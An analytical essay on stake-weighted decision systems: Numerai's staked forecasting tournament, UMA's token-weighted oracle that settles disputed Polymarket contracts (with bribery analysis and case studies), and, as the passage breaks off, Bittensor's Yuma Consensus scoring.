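Numerai, a hedge fund, has run a staked forecasting tournament for years. According to its blog, it gives away financial data, lets anyone train machine-learning models on it, and combines the best models into a Meta Model that manages the fund's money. Participants predict how stocks will perform relative to one another. Two sister tournaments, Signals and Crypto, score stock and cryptocurrency predictions that people make from their own data. Nearly everything published about how the system works comes from the company or its users.

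Staking is optional. Participants who stake lock up NMR, the company's token, and Numerai's *Staking* page, which covers Signals, says that they give the company permission to add payouts to the stake or burn part of it, according to their scores. Burned tokens are destroyed. The Japanese edition of Numerai's documentation gives the Signals formula as

payout = stake × payout factor × (FNC + 2 × MMC)

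with a limit of 5% of the stake per round in either direction. FNC measures how well the predictions matched the results after removing the effect of known factors. MMC, or Meta Model contribution, measures how much the predictions add to the combined model. With a payout factor of 1, a stake of 1,000 NMR that scores 0.01 and 0.005 earns 20 NMR. If both scores are negative by the same amounts, Numerai burns 20 NMR.

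The payout is proportional to the stake, so Numerai has the same flaw as the 2008 mechanism. Anyone who expects a positive score earns most by staking as much as they can, whether they expect a score of 0.001 or 0.05. The company's *Office Hours with Arbitrage* says payouts depend on scores and not on rank, so losers don't pay winners as they do in the 2008 mechanism.

In Numerai's main tournament and in Crypto, participants now make a separate stake for each round and model. According to *Atomic Blockchain Staking*, they can claim each stake, adjusted for its gain or loss, once the round settles, and restake it in the same transaction. Under the older system, which Signals still uses, one stake covers several unsettled rounds. Separate stakes let participants stake more on the rounds they feel sure of, as wagering mechanisms are designed to allow.

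The stake-weighted Meta Model averages the staked predictions, weighting each model in proportion to its stake. Weights therefore shift towards good models through payouts, burns and people's decisions to add or withdraw tokens. Payouts and burns work slowly. A model that loses 2% of its stake each round takes 34 rounds to lose half of it, and its owner can add to the stake at any time.

The payout factor can slow this further. Numerai's *Announcing new payouts system mini-release* explains that the factor applies once total stakes pass a threshold, at that time 300,000 NMR in the main tournament and 100,000 in Signals. The factor shrinks burns as well as payouts. At a factor of 0.25, the same bad model would lose 0.5% a round and take 138 rounds to lose half its stake. The threshold limits what Numerai has to pay, but as more people stake, it also weakens the correction that is supposed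 to improve the weights.

### Whether Numerai's weights follow skill

The strongest evidence about Numerai's weights comes from a company forum announcement, *changing scoring payouts again to mmc only*. At the time, participants could choose which scores to stake on. Many staked large sums on CORR, which measures how well their predictions matched the results, and nothing on their contribution to the Meta Model. According to the announcement, many large stakers had persistently negative contributions that year, far worse than those of the benchmark models Numerai publishes for anyone to copy. They lost hardly any stake because their CORR was flat or acceptable, so people who were making the Meta Model worse could keep a large share of the weight in it.

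Numerai's remedy was to pay only for contribution, so that payouts and burns would improve the weights. This is better than rewarding accuracy alone because it gives little or nothing to people who copy an accurate forecaster. In the 2008 mechanism, nine such copiers earn the same return as the original, although they only repeat the same errors.

Copying Numerai's benchmark models doesn't seem to be profitable. In July 2026, the *BENCHMARK_MODELS* account page showed one-year losses of between 2% and 16% of the stake on several of its models. Such losses would be expected if payouts reward predictions the Meta Model doesn't already contain, but a bad year for all models would also produce them.

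None of this shows whether equal or performance-based weights would have done better. The company could test that by recombining old submissions with each set of weights and comparing the results. Equal weights would invite Sybil attacks.

In a thread on Numerai's forum, *Are the Meta Model weights optimal?*, one user argued for weights that don't favour people who are more willing to take risks. Another replied that stake weighting seems to work well and that the company hasn't found anything better, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. Weighting by score needs a long history, and the reply raised another practical problem with it. Numerai never sees the models themselves, so a participant can replace a model overnight and keep the old one's record. The user suggested keeping the stakes and adjusting them by each person's staked record, which would follow the person even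 if the model changed.

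## Deciding facts by token-weighted vote

A prediction market can't pay out until someone establishes what happened. A company that runs an exchange can decide this itself, but a blockchain contract needs an oracle to supply the result. This is easy for bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a set period, which Polymarket settles using a price feed from Chainlink, an oracle service. For most other questions, Polymarket relies on people to report the result, and if they keep disagreeing, a token-weighted vote decides.

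### Paying people to agree

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the idea behind most such votes in *SchellingCoin* (2014). He wanted to give people a reason to report outside facts honestly.

His solution came from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on focal points. Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms get the same list of eight numbers and will go free only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match one time in eight. But if one of the numbers is 100,000 and the rest are numbers like 59,049 and 132,156, most people choose 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to find it special.

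In Buterin's scheme, participants report a fact such as the price of ether in dollars. Each person first submits a hash, a scrambled version of the answer that commits them to it without revealing it, and discloses the answer later. The program sorts the answers and pays everyone in the middle half, without checking them against the actual price. Buterin expected honest reports anyway, because the truth is the most obvious answer to agree on and people who can't talk to each other would struggle to coordinate on a particular lie. He compared them to suspects questioned by detectives in separate rooms.

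The scheme also needs protection against Sybil attacks, which Buterin left to proof of work, proof of stake or something similar. Influence over the answer would therefore depend on computing power or money.

Several later systems also pay people for siding with the majority. In Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin, bettors trade in bitcoin, and people who stake a separate reputation token report the outcomes. Augur brought a similar design to Ethereum. *ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018) proposed assigning questions to voters at random. Kleros works like a court and picks jurors by lot from people who have staked its token. It has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to *Accord* (Schuh, 2026).

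### How UMA settles a question

UMA is the oracle that Polymarket uses for questions people have to judge. Documentation from UMA and Polymarket describes the procedure.

1. Someone proposes an outcome, such as "yes", and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
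3. A dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to people who have staked the UMA token.
4. For 24 to 48 hours, anyone can post evidence and arguments on UMA's Discord server.
5. Stakers have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
6. An outcome wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it and at least five million tokens take part. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round, and after four such delays it can lapse.
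7. Stakers who voted for another outcome, or didn't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who voted with the majority.

A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days to settle. A proposer who wins the vote also receives half of the disputer's bond. If a successful disputer earns the same, they risk $750 to gain $375, so disputing is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the voters are more than two-thirds likely to agree. People with large bets on the outcome have a stronger reason to dispute. In newer UMA software that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited, an approved account settles undisputed requests, but disputed ones still go to the vote.

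Slashing is a small part of what stakers earn or lose. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which documents the voting system, explains that stakers also share newly issued tokens in proportion to their stake, however they vote. UMA now issues 0.155 of these tokens per second. The proposal to cut issuance to that rate, posted on the governance site Goverland, estimated that stakers would earn 22.6% a year, which implies that about 21.6 million tokens were staked.

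At that return, a staker could be wrong or absent on about 226 votes a year before the penalties cancelled the pay. UMA chose the 0.1% penalty so that someone who missed every vote would earn roughly nothing, given how often votes took place before 2023. Weight shifts slowly under this rule, since a staker who was always in the minority would take 693 votes to lose half their stake, ignoring the new tokens.

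### Why knowing the answer isn't enough

A voter's penalties and rewards depend on how others vote. Suppose 80% of the stake usually ends up on the winning side. The other 20% loses 0.1% of its stake, and the winners share that loss in proportion to their holdings, gaining 0.025%. A voter who has staked 10,000 tokens would therefore lose 10 tokens on the losing side or gain 2.5 on the winning side.

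| | Yes wins | No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | +2.5 tokens | −10 tokens |
| Vote no | −10 tokens | +2.5 tokens |
| Don't vote | −10 tokens | −10 tokens |

Suppose this voter has read the documents and is certain that the right answer is no, but sees a 60% chance that the large holders will carry the vote for yes. Voting yes gives an average of 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.5 tokens, and voting no gives 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 10 = −5. The voter's certainty about the facts doesn't affect either figure, and the voter does better to join the large holders.

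Schuh derives the same result for juries, where a juror's expected payment rises with the chance that their answer becomes the final ruling. Adler and colleagues accept that a unanimous vote for any answer, true or false, is stable, because a lone dissenter only loses money. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) acknowledges of voters that "matching the majority is how they get paid", and argues that they will expect one another to tell the truth.

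That expectation is reasonable when the answer is obvious, such as who won a football match. It is weaker when a question can be read in two ways, because voters then have no single obvious answer to converge on. Polymarket sometimes publishes a clarification of a question's rules and asks voters to take it into account. This gives voters something to converge on, but the clarification comes from the company that lists the market.

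A large holder's answer can also become the focal point. In UMA's system, an outcome needs 65% of all staked tokens. If voters know that a whale with 25% favours yes, then yes needs 53% of the remaining stake and no needs 87%. A voter who is unsure how the rest will vote therefore has a reason to lean towards the whale's answer. Buterin gave a more extreme example in 2014, in which someone with 49% of the votes announces a false answer in advance and others follow for fear of ending up in the minority.

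Secret ballots make this harder but don't prevent it, because voters can announce their choice and prove it. As Schuh explains, voters keep a vote secret by mixing it with a random number before submitting it. Anyone who learns both the vote and the number can check them against the public record.

Voters may also have bets on the question they are deciding. On 4 December 2026, CoinMarketCap valued the 92 million UMA tokens in circulation at $18.9 million, or about 20.5 cents each. A voter with a quarter of the staked tokens would hold about $1.1 million worth, and the 0.1% penalty for losing a vote would be about $1,100. If that voter also held a million yes contracts bought at 10 cents each, a yes ruling would bring a profit of $900,000. The penalty alone can't deter such a voter.

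### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a cheaper way to corrupt these votes, found by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is no, and each voter who sides with the majority earns $10. A briber who wants a yes promises $11 to everyone who votes yes, payable only if the majority votes no.

| | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
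|---|---|---|
| Vote no | $10 | $0 |
| Vote yes, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote yes, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting yes pays more however the others vote. If everyone votes yes, yes wins and the briber owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the briber pays them if it fails. The briber must make the promise credible, for instance by locking the money in a blockchain contract.

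Under UMA's rules, the promise could be small. If "no" still won with 65% of the stake, each "yes" voter would lose 0.1% of their stake and miss a gain of about 0.05%. Compensating the "yes" voters, who hold the other 35%, would take about 11,600 tokens, or $2,400. This covers only the penalties and rewards for voting. Voters also own the token, whose price might collapse after a false ruling.

The threat of a collapse matters much less to small holders. Someone with 10,000 tokens has about $2,050 to lose. If their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, supporting the attack costs them about $2 on average. A whale with a quarter of the stake whose vote decides the result half the time would lose about $550,000 on average. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* makes this argument about Bitcoin-style mining, where a small miner's choice barely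 affects whether an attack succeeds and other people bear most of the damage. Spreading weight among many people makes a vote more accurate when they judge independently, but it can also make them cheaper to bribe.

One defence Buterin considered is to let each round of voting decide who deserved payment in the round before, so that the briber has to corrupt every later round as well. But if voters expect the briber to corrupt some distant round, they have a reason to cooperate with the briber in all the earlier ones.

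Sztorc proposed taking a larger share of the minority's deposits when the vote is close, up to the whole deposit when it splits nearly evenly. A bribe then has to exceed the deposit, so only someone with enough money to pay off half the voters can credibly promise one. UMA's flat 0.1% penalty offers little of this protection.

Honest voters could also agree to vote 51% for the truth and 49% for the lie, so that the truth wins and the briber still has to pay. But each of them would earn more by voting for the lie.

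Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, concluded that a large enough attacker can still exploit systems of this kind. But he also pointed out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and had survived anyway, perhaps because enough people act out of more than short-term self-interest. He thought voting schemes might work in practice for the same reason.

### What it costs to control the vote

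UMA judges its security by comparing the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker would have to spend to control the vote, with the profit from corruption, which is what they could gain by it. Under the rule in older UMA documentation, the cost had to exceed the total profit available from every contract that used the oracle, because an attacker with a majority could falsify all the answers at once. The rule assumed that 51% of the voting tokens would be enough for control, so all the voting tokens together had to be worth more than twice the total profit.

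The 21.6 million staked tokens are worth about $4.4 million at 20.5 cents each. An attacker who can take over existing stakes needs 14 million tokens, worth $2.9 million, to reach the 65% threshold. An attacker who has to outvote the existing stakers with newly bought tokens needs about 40 million, which would cost $8.2 million at the same price. Buying that many would raise the price, since they make up more than two-fifths of all the tokens in circulation. Blocking a decision costs less, because someone who takes over slightly more than 35% of the stake, worth about $1.6 million, can stop any outcome from reaching the threshold.

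Disputed questions can involve much more money than this. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on a single disputed market in June. If the $345 million is total trading volume, much less money depended on the answer, but even 5% of it would be $17 million, about twice the $8.2 million.

The attacker's profit also depends on how many contracts they can buy cheaply. To make $9 million, they would have to find people willing to sell ten million yes contracts at 10 cents each. Buying that many would attract attention and push up the price.

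An attacker loses the full purchase price only if the token becomes worthless. UMA makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw their tokens, so that the price can fall before an attacker sells. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* acknowledges that attackers could probably still sell for something. If the price halved, 14 million tokens worth $2.9 million would lose $1.4 million of their value.

People can stake new tokens until the secret-voting period closes, so an attacker can wait for a valuable dispute before committing any money. UMA also has to know how much money depends on its answers, and it lists "parasitic usage" as an open problem.

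According to UMA, the total profit has to include every contract that relies on the vote. But anyone can write a contract that copies a published answer.

UMA's main tool for keeping the cost of corrupting a vote above the profit was to raise its fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens. The token's price has moved far more than such purchases could offset. It peaked at $43.37 in February 2021, when the 14 million tokens that now cost $2.9 million would have cost about $610 million. The security of the vote depends on this price, which can fall for reasons unrelated to how well people vote.

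### How accurate such votes could be

Adler and colleagues calculated how often a stake-weighted vote would be right under their design, Astraea. Voters put down a small stake of limited size before they know which question they will get, and the system then assigns them one at random. If honest voters are right with probability q, and an attacker controls a share p of all the votes, the chance that any one vote is wrong is

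1 − q + p × q

If honest voters are right 80% of the time and an attacker has 25% of the votes, the chance of a wrong vote rises from 20% to 40%. With 20 votes per question, the attacker gets a false result on a particular question 12.8% of the time. With 100 votes per question, this falls to 1.7%. More votes help only while the chance of a wrong vote is below one half, so at this level of honest accuracy the attacker's share has to stay below 37.5%.

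Much of the protection against manipulation comes from assigning votes to questions at random. Suppose 100 questions get 20 votes each, and an attacker has 100 of the 2,000 votes. Under random assignment, the attacker has a 0.28% chance of falsifying any given question. An attacker who could choose where to vote would need 11 votes to win a question, so 100 votes could falsify nine. UMA lacks this protection because all its stakers vote on every question.

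Astraea is also designed to keep poor judges out. If voters stake 1,000 units on a question, those on the winning side might share a bounty of 250, while those on the losing side lose their whole stake. When nearly all of the stake is on the winning side, voting is therefore profitable only for people who are right more than 80% of the time.

The calculation assumes that honest voters judge independently and report what they believe. It leaves out voters who know the truth but vote with the large holders, though this is harder when they can't see which questions the attacker has drawn.

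Schuh's Accord and Kleros use small juries instead of asking every token holder, and a person's chance of selection is proportional to their stake. In Accord, each juror has one vote. The first jury has 3 people, and anyone who pays can appeal to a jury of 7, then 15 and finally 31.

| Jury size | Majority is right, if each juror is right 55% of the time | Attacker with 40% of the stake gets most seats | Attacker with 60% of the stake gets most seats |
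|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 35% | 65% |
| 31 | 71% | 13% | 87% |

A larger jury is harder to control for an attacker who holds less than half of the stake, but easier for one who holds more than half. Appeals to larger juries therefore can't protect against an attacker with a majority of the stake.

Schuh calculates the effects of jurors' mistakes and the attacker's seats separately, but combining them gives a worse result. If an attacker has 40% of the stake and the other jurors are right 80% of the time, each seat votes correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A jury of three is then right 47% of the time, and a jury of 31 only 41% of the time. Larger juries are therefore less accurate here, even though the attacker holds less than half the stake.

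Accord allows each account one seat per jury, but a large token holder can split its stake across several accounts. Schuh lets a court require credentials from its jurors, such as proof that they are licensed dentists. This makes extra accounts harder to get, but it also makes the court depend on whoever issues the credentials.

Appeals change what jurors have to predict. Accord pays jurors in every round according to the final ruling, so a lone honest juror on a jury of three earns the whole pot if the final jury agrees. Jurors therefore have a reason to vote truthfully if they expect the last jury to find the truth. Appeals also make bribery more expensive. An attacker who wants to hold a false ruling through all four juries has to buy 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 votes. In Schuh's example, each juror earns a fee of $5 and risks $200 (assuming the collateral is in dollars), so the bribes would come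 to at least 30 × $205 = $6,150. Schuh advises using such a court only for disputes worth less than the cost of corrupting it. The $6,150 estimate assumes that the victim keeps appealing, but an attacker could pay the victim to stop.

### The case for voting

UMA's best argument is that it rarely needs the vote. In April 2025 it reported that nobody disputed 98.6% of requests, and according to its current documentation, 99.8% settle without a vote. Polymarket's 2024 presidential election market settled this way. For most questions, the bond and the threat of a vote are enough to get an answer that no one contests, and how the tokens are distributed has no visible effect.

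These figures don't measure how accurate the votes are. Most questions have obvious answers, and a low dispute rate could also mean that people don't expect the voters to side with them. Someone certain that a proposal is false should still not risk $750 if they think they have only an even chance of winning the vote.

A token loses value when it is discredited, which deters whales more than small holders. This deterrent works best against obvious lies. A disputed reading of an ambiguous question may hardly move the price, so a whale can profit from it at little cost.

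Some systems also have safeguards in case a vote fails. Kleros lets its users split off a new version of the token if someone captures a majority, and UMA has an emergency procedure for bypassing the normal vote. Accord has no such split, but each court can use a different token as collateral, so capturing one doesn't give control of the others. These measures are meant for an attacker who has taken over the system, but a large token holder can affect a result without taking over. In March 2025, according to Schuh, someone with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket market.

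## Disputed Polymarket outcomes, 2025 and 2026

That $7 million contract was a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The two governments were still negotiating in late March and did not sign until 30 April. Someone proposed "yes" before the deadline, another user challenged it, and UMA's voters confirmed the "yes". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, treat this as a plain failure because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. They add that nothing independent can correct a final vote.

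*When the Oracle Is the Attack* (Antoine, 2026) attributes 5 million of the votes, a quarter of the total, to one holder using three accounts. That wasn't enough to decide the result alone, because holders voted with about 20 million tokens and the 65% rule required at least 13 million for "yes". Other people must have supplied at least 8 million of those.

Why other voters sided with the whale is still disputed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, suggests that they may have been afraid to oppose it. Some may also have counted press reports from February that Kyiv had accepted the terms. The whale needed their votes, but "yes" would probably have failed without its 5 million tokens.

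### Who casts the votes

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg each published counts of UMA's voters in May 2026. Osipovich and Kessler's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (2026) reported the Journal's analysis of blockchain and Polymarket records. Bloomberg's count covers a longer period, and its main figures appear in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* and BlockBeats' *Polymarket Dispute Resolution Dominated by Whale Minority* (2026). UMA had already published a rebuttal of its critics, *Fact vs. Fiction*, in September 2025.

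| Source | Period | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | Autumn 2025 | Top five wallets 45.6%, top 13 more than 65% |
| Wall Street Journal (Osipovich and Kessler) | Year to May 2026 | Ten largest wallets, more than half in most disputes |
| Bloomberg (Outlook Money, BlockBeats) | Three years to May 2026 | Nine of more than 6,400 wallets, about half of all votes |
| UMA | September 2025 | Largest active voter, 2.07 million of about 23 million tokens (9%) |

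If nine wallets split half the votes equally and thousands of others split the rest, the effective number of voters is 36. A less even split makes the number smaller.

In its rebuttal, UMA denies that whales control outcomes. Its main argument is that deciding a vote alone would take about 15 million staked tokens, and no active voter has anywhere near that many. UMA also explains that an address with 34.6 million tokens, which critics had taken for a single whale, is the contract that holds hundreds of voters' stakes. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts the newspapers, which didn't report that any one wallet could decide a vote.

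The figures for the largest voters conflict. If nobody holds more than 9% of the votes, the top five can hold at most 45%, and UMA says stakes are significantly smaller further down the list. *SoK* puts the top five at 45.6% only about a month later. Either one figure is wrong or they use different totals.

All of these counts are of wallets, not people. The holder in the Ukraine vote had three accounts averaging 1.7 million tokens, so none of them may have stood out on UMA's list. UMA also mentions addresses that hold up to about 7 million tokens but don't vote. If an owner staked 7 million tokens alongside the usual 23 million, they would have 23% of the votes, nearly the same share as the holder in the Ukraine vote.

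UMA says that its top voters often disagree, yet by Bloomberg's count the nine largest wallets were on the winning side in almost all disputes. That record doesn't show that they judge well, because they hold half the votes between them and no outcome could reach 65% if all nine opposed it. Nor does it show that they dictate results, because UMA reports that votes often end with more than 90% agreement, which puts almost everyone on the winning side.

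UMA argues that the penalty makes honesty profitable. In its example, a holder with 2 million tokens backs a false answer and loses 2,000 of them, worth about $2,800 at the time. In early December 2026, the same penalty was worth about $410.

### Voters who have bet on the result

Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.

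Barron's found that voters had active bets on the result in 36 (72%) of 50 randomly sampled disputed markets (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). That is too far from the other newspaper's figure of one in five to be sampling luck, so the two newspapers probably used different rules for linking wallets or for what counted as a stake.

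Every voter in the Barron's sample who had a bet voted the way they had bet. Polymarket replied that the penalty is a strong deterrent, whatever bets a voter holds. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said these votes were "meaningless to the final resolution" because they didn't change any result.

Anyone who honestly believes that "yes" is right will both buy it and vote for it, so voting in line with a bet does not prove bad faith. A better test would be how often voters with bets back an answer that neutral judges reject, but neither newspaper measured that.

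The penalty is too small, though, to outweigh a voter's financial interest in the outcome. A voter with 2 million tokens would lose $410, while raising the chance of winning a $50,000 payout by one percentage point is worth $500.

A committee member known as Scout defended voting on his own bets. The committee votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens through the startup UMA.rocks, which has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to ReadOn's *Strange Judges* (2026). Scout told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest", and that voters without bets spend at most five minutes on research. UMA.rocks removed him after allegations of manipulation, which he denied.

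Scout's argument resembles Robin Hanson's case for markets, in which people with money at risk do the research. In a market, however, a trader who bets on something false loses money when the contract settles, whereas a voter who has made the same bet can help settle the contract in their own favour. The bet still gives the voter a reason to find out the truth, but no longer a reason to report it.

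A dispute about a phone call shows how such votes can shift. One contract, with about $12 million bet on it, paid out if Donald Trump talked to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, and the price of "yes" rose to 96.5 cents although there was no new news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "no".

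UMA maintains in its rebuttal that Discord posts don't dictate outcomes, and this vote did go against the whale who had posted there. But traders treated one large voter's announcement as almost decisive, and the voters who switched responded to the company's reading of the evidence. People behave this way when the system pays them for matching the majority.

### Quarrels over wording

Three of the best-known disputes were about what a contract meant, and everyone agreed on most of the facts.

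#### Zelenskyy's suit

One Polymarket contract paid out if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and that the pieces didn't match (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

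According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the answer changed from "yes" to "no" after nine days and several disputes. The vote was at least consistent with the ruling by UMA's voters in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Angry traders alleged manipulation, which Lambur denied.

Trading on the contract about what Zelenskyy would wear came to $242 million. About $138 million of that, more than 57%, took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then traders were betting on how token holders would vote rather than on his clothes, and the token holders could trade too.

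#### Strategy's bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is best known for its large holdings of bitcoin. The contract read "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million.

The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes how people twice proposed "no" and others twice challenged it. Holders of "yes" argued that the date of the sale should decide the outcome. Polymarket couldn't override the vote, but it posted a bulletin for the voters: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." While the vote was pending, "yes" traded at 12 cents, although the sale was known to have happened in time. The voters chose "no".

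Critics said large token holders had voted to protect their own bets, but the published accounts don't show how the votes split or who held bets. A jury with equal votes would have reached the same answer if it had followed the bulletin. The problem was the contract, which didn't specify whether the sale or its announcement had to come before the deadline.

#### Peace with Iran

The contract with a deadline of 15 June 2026 required a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran. Under its rules, an agreement counted only if it stated that the fighting was over or would stop for good, or otherwise made clear that peace would last. On 15 June the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. Trump had called the deal complete the day before, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed it.

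Holders of "no" pointed out that the memorandum included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks. On 17 June, after the deadline, Trump said that if he didn't like the agreement, "we'll go back to shooting at them". By that morning, with voting still open, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). A Struct market listing (2026) from about the same time shows the contract at 100% "yes", with $144 million of trading. *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) shows that the $345 million in earlier headlines was the total for a group of Iran contracts with different deadlines.

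With 99% agreement, almost any other way of weighting those votes would have produced the same answer. The agreement is still surprising, because thousands of traders read the text in opposite ways. Either the case for "yes" was stronger than the losers thought, or voters saw which answer was winning the argument and backed it, and the vote totals would look the same in both cases.

A smaller dispute from the same spring followed the same pattern. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* describes a Canadian who bet $567 that there would be no ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the votes were for counting it as such a ceasefire.

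### A contract that names its own judge

In early December 2026, UMA's process was handling a contract on the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. The contract settles as "yes" if bitcoin leaves one of those wallets, or the owner swaps it, by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 December. Nobody knows who Satoshi is, so the rules accept any wallet that Arkham, a blockchain-analysis company, labels as Satoshi's. A transaction doesn't count if Arkham withdraws the label or names someone else as the source.

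By 6 December, people had twice proposed settling Polymarket's contract on Satoshi wallets as "yes", and others had challenged both proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). The contract was still unsettled and would settle as "no" without a qualifying transaction by the deadline.

The rule spares voters a question they cannot answer, but it makes Arkham's label determine who gets paid, and Arkham can change that label during trading. If Arkham closed permanently, the contract would be settled by a consensus of credible sources, the same kind of test voters had to apply to the phone call between Trump and Xi.

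### How often stake is the problem

Famous disputes are a biased sample, because people complain about votes that look wrong or cost them a lot of money. Two studies that also cover ordinary disputes suggest that most are less troubling.

Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they examined were against proposals made before the contract's resolution time. These are errors about facts or timing, and voters usually have an obvious answer to converge on. The Ukraine dispute also began with such an error, but the vote confirmed it.

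Wen and colleagues tested whether AI language models with web access could reproduce UMA's decisions. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that had since settled, along with Polymarket's rules, and told them to search only for information published before each decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA in 232 cases (89.6%), and three of the five matched it at least 88% of the time.

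The models' agreement with UMA is a good sign, because rulings that mostly served whales' bets would be hard to predict from public evidence alone. But agreement with UMA doesn't measure accuracy, and the models could have found the same Polymarket clarifications that the voters followed. The 27 cases in which the best model disagreed with UMA aren't necessarily UMA's errors, since models also make mistakes.

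The models did badly at predicting from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from unfolding events and conflicting reports rather than from unclear wording. The cases above suggest that the two causes work together, because events can make apparently clear wording ambiguous, as when a president wore something close to a suit.

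On this evidence, weighting by stake is at fault in a small minority of disputes, and the Ukraine dispute is the clearest case. The disputes over wording would have divided any panel. Stake weighting also lets someone with a large bet buy more say over which reading wins. That risk is greatest when both readings are plausible, because a self-interested vote then looks like an honest one.

### What the reforms change

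In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a change that lets only whitelisted accounts propose outcomes for Polymarket's contracts. The whitelist includes people with a record of accurate proposals, so this step now selects people by track record. The change also addresses the premature proposals that caused more than half of the challenges in Liu and colleagues' data.

Disputes still rose. About 230 contracts went to a vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket also listed many more contracts in that time, and it told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote over the previous year. These figures can't show how many disputes the whitelist prevented.

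The whitelist does not reduce the concentration of voting power, because the same stakers vote with the same weights. It might have stopped the premature proposal in the Ukraine market, but anyone can still force a vote by challenging two correct proposals in a row.

Polymarket's clarifications have more effect on the results. In the disputes over Strategy and Trump's phone call, the final vote matched Polymarket's statement. This reduces the whales' power but gives more to Polymarket, which lists the contracts and has a commercial interest in them. Polymarket has also refunded traders after one vote that it thought UMA had got wrong, though not after the Ukraine vote.

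The company's newer platform for US customers doesn't use UMA, but the international platform, which handles the vast majority of trading, still does. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. None of the changes so far limits how many tokens one holder can vote with, or stops people from voting on contracts they have money in.

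## Bittensor and paying for quality by stake-weighted judgement

UMA's voters usually choose between yes and no. Stakers on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to supply AI, have the vaguer task of judging how good somebody's work is. Suppliers, called miners, do work such as generating text or images, predicting protein structures and collecting data. Other participants, called validators, test and score the miners, and the network pays out new tokens according to the scores.

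The network has up to 128 subnets, each devoted to one kind of task. A subnet has at most 256 participants, and its owner decides what miners must do and how validators should test them. Miners receive 41% of the tokens a subnet pays out, validators 41% and the owner 18%. Holders of TAO, the network's main token, can stake it behind a validator and share the earnings, so a validator's stake is partly other people's money.

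Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, which specifies the scoring system, explains why the network relies on judgement. A storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a file is still there, but no such proof exists for the quality of an essay. Different validators may also test the same miner on different tasks. Honest validators can therefore give different scores, which helps those who want to inflate the scores of their own miners.

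### Yuma Consensus, step by step

Bittensor's answer is a procedure called Yuma Consensus, which runs in each subnet every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.

1. Each validator submits a score for every miner it has tested. One validator's scores add up to 1.
2. For each miner, the program finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. This is the stake-weighted median.
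3. The program clips every score above the median down to it. Lower scores stay as they are.
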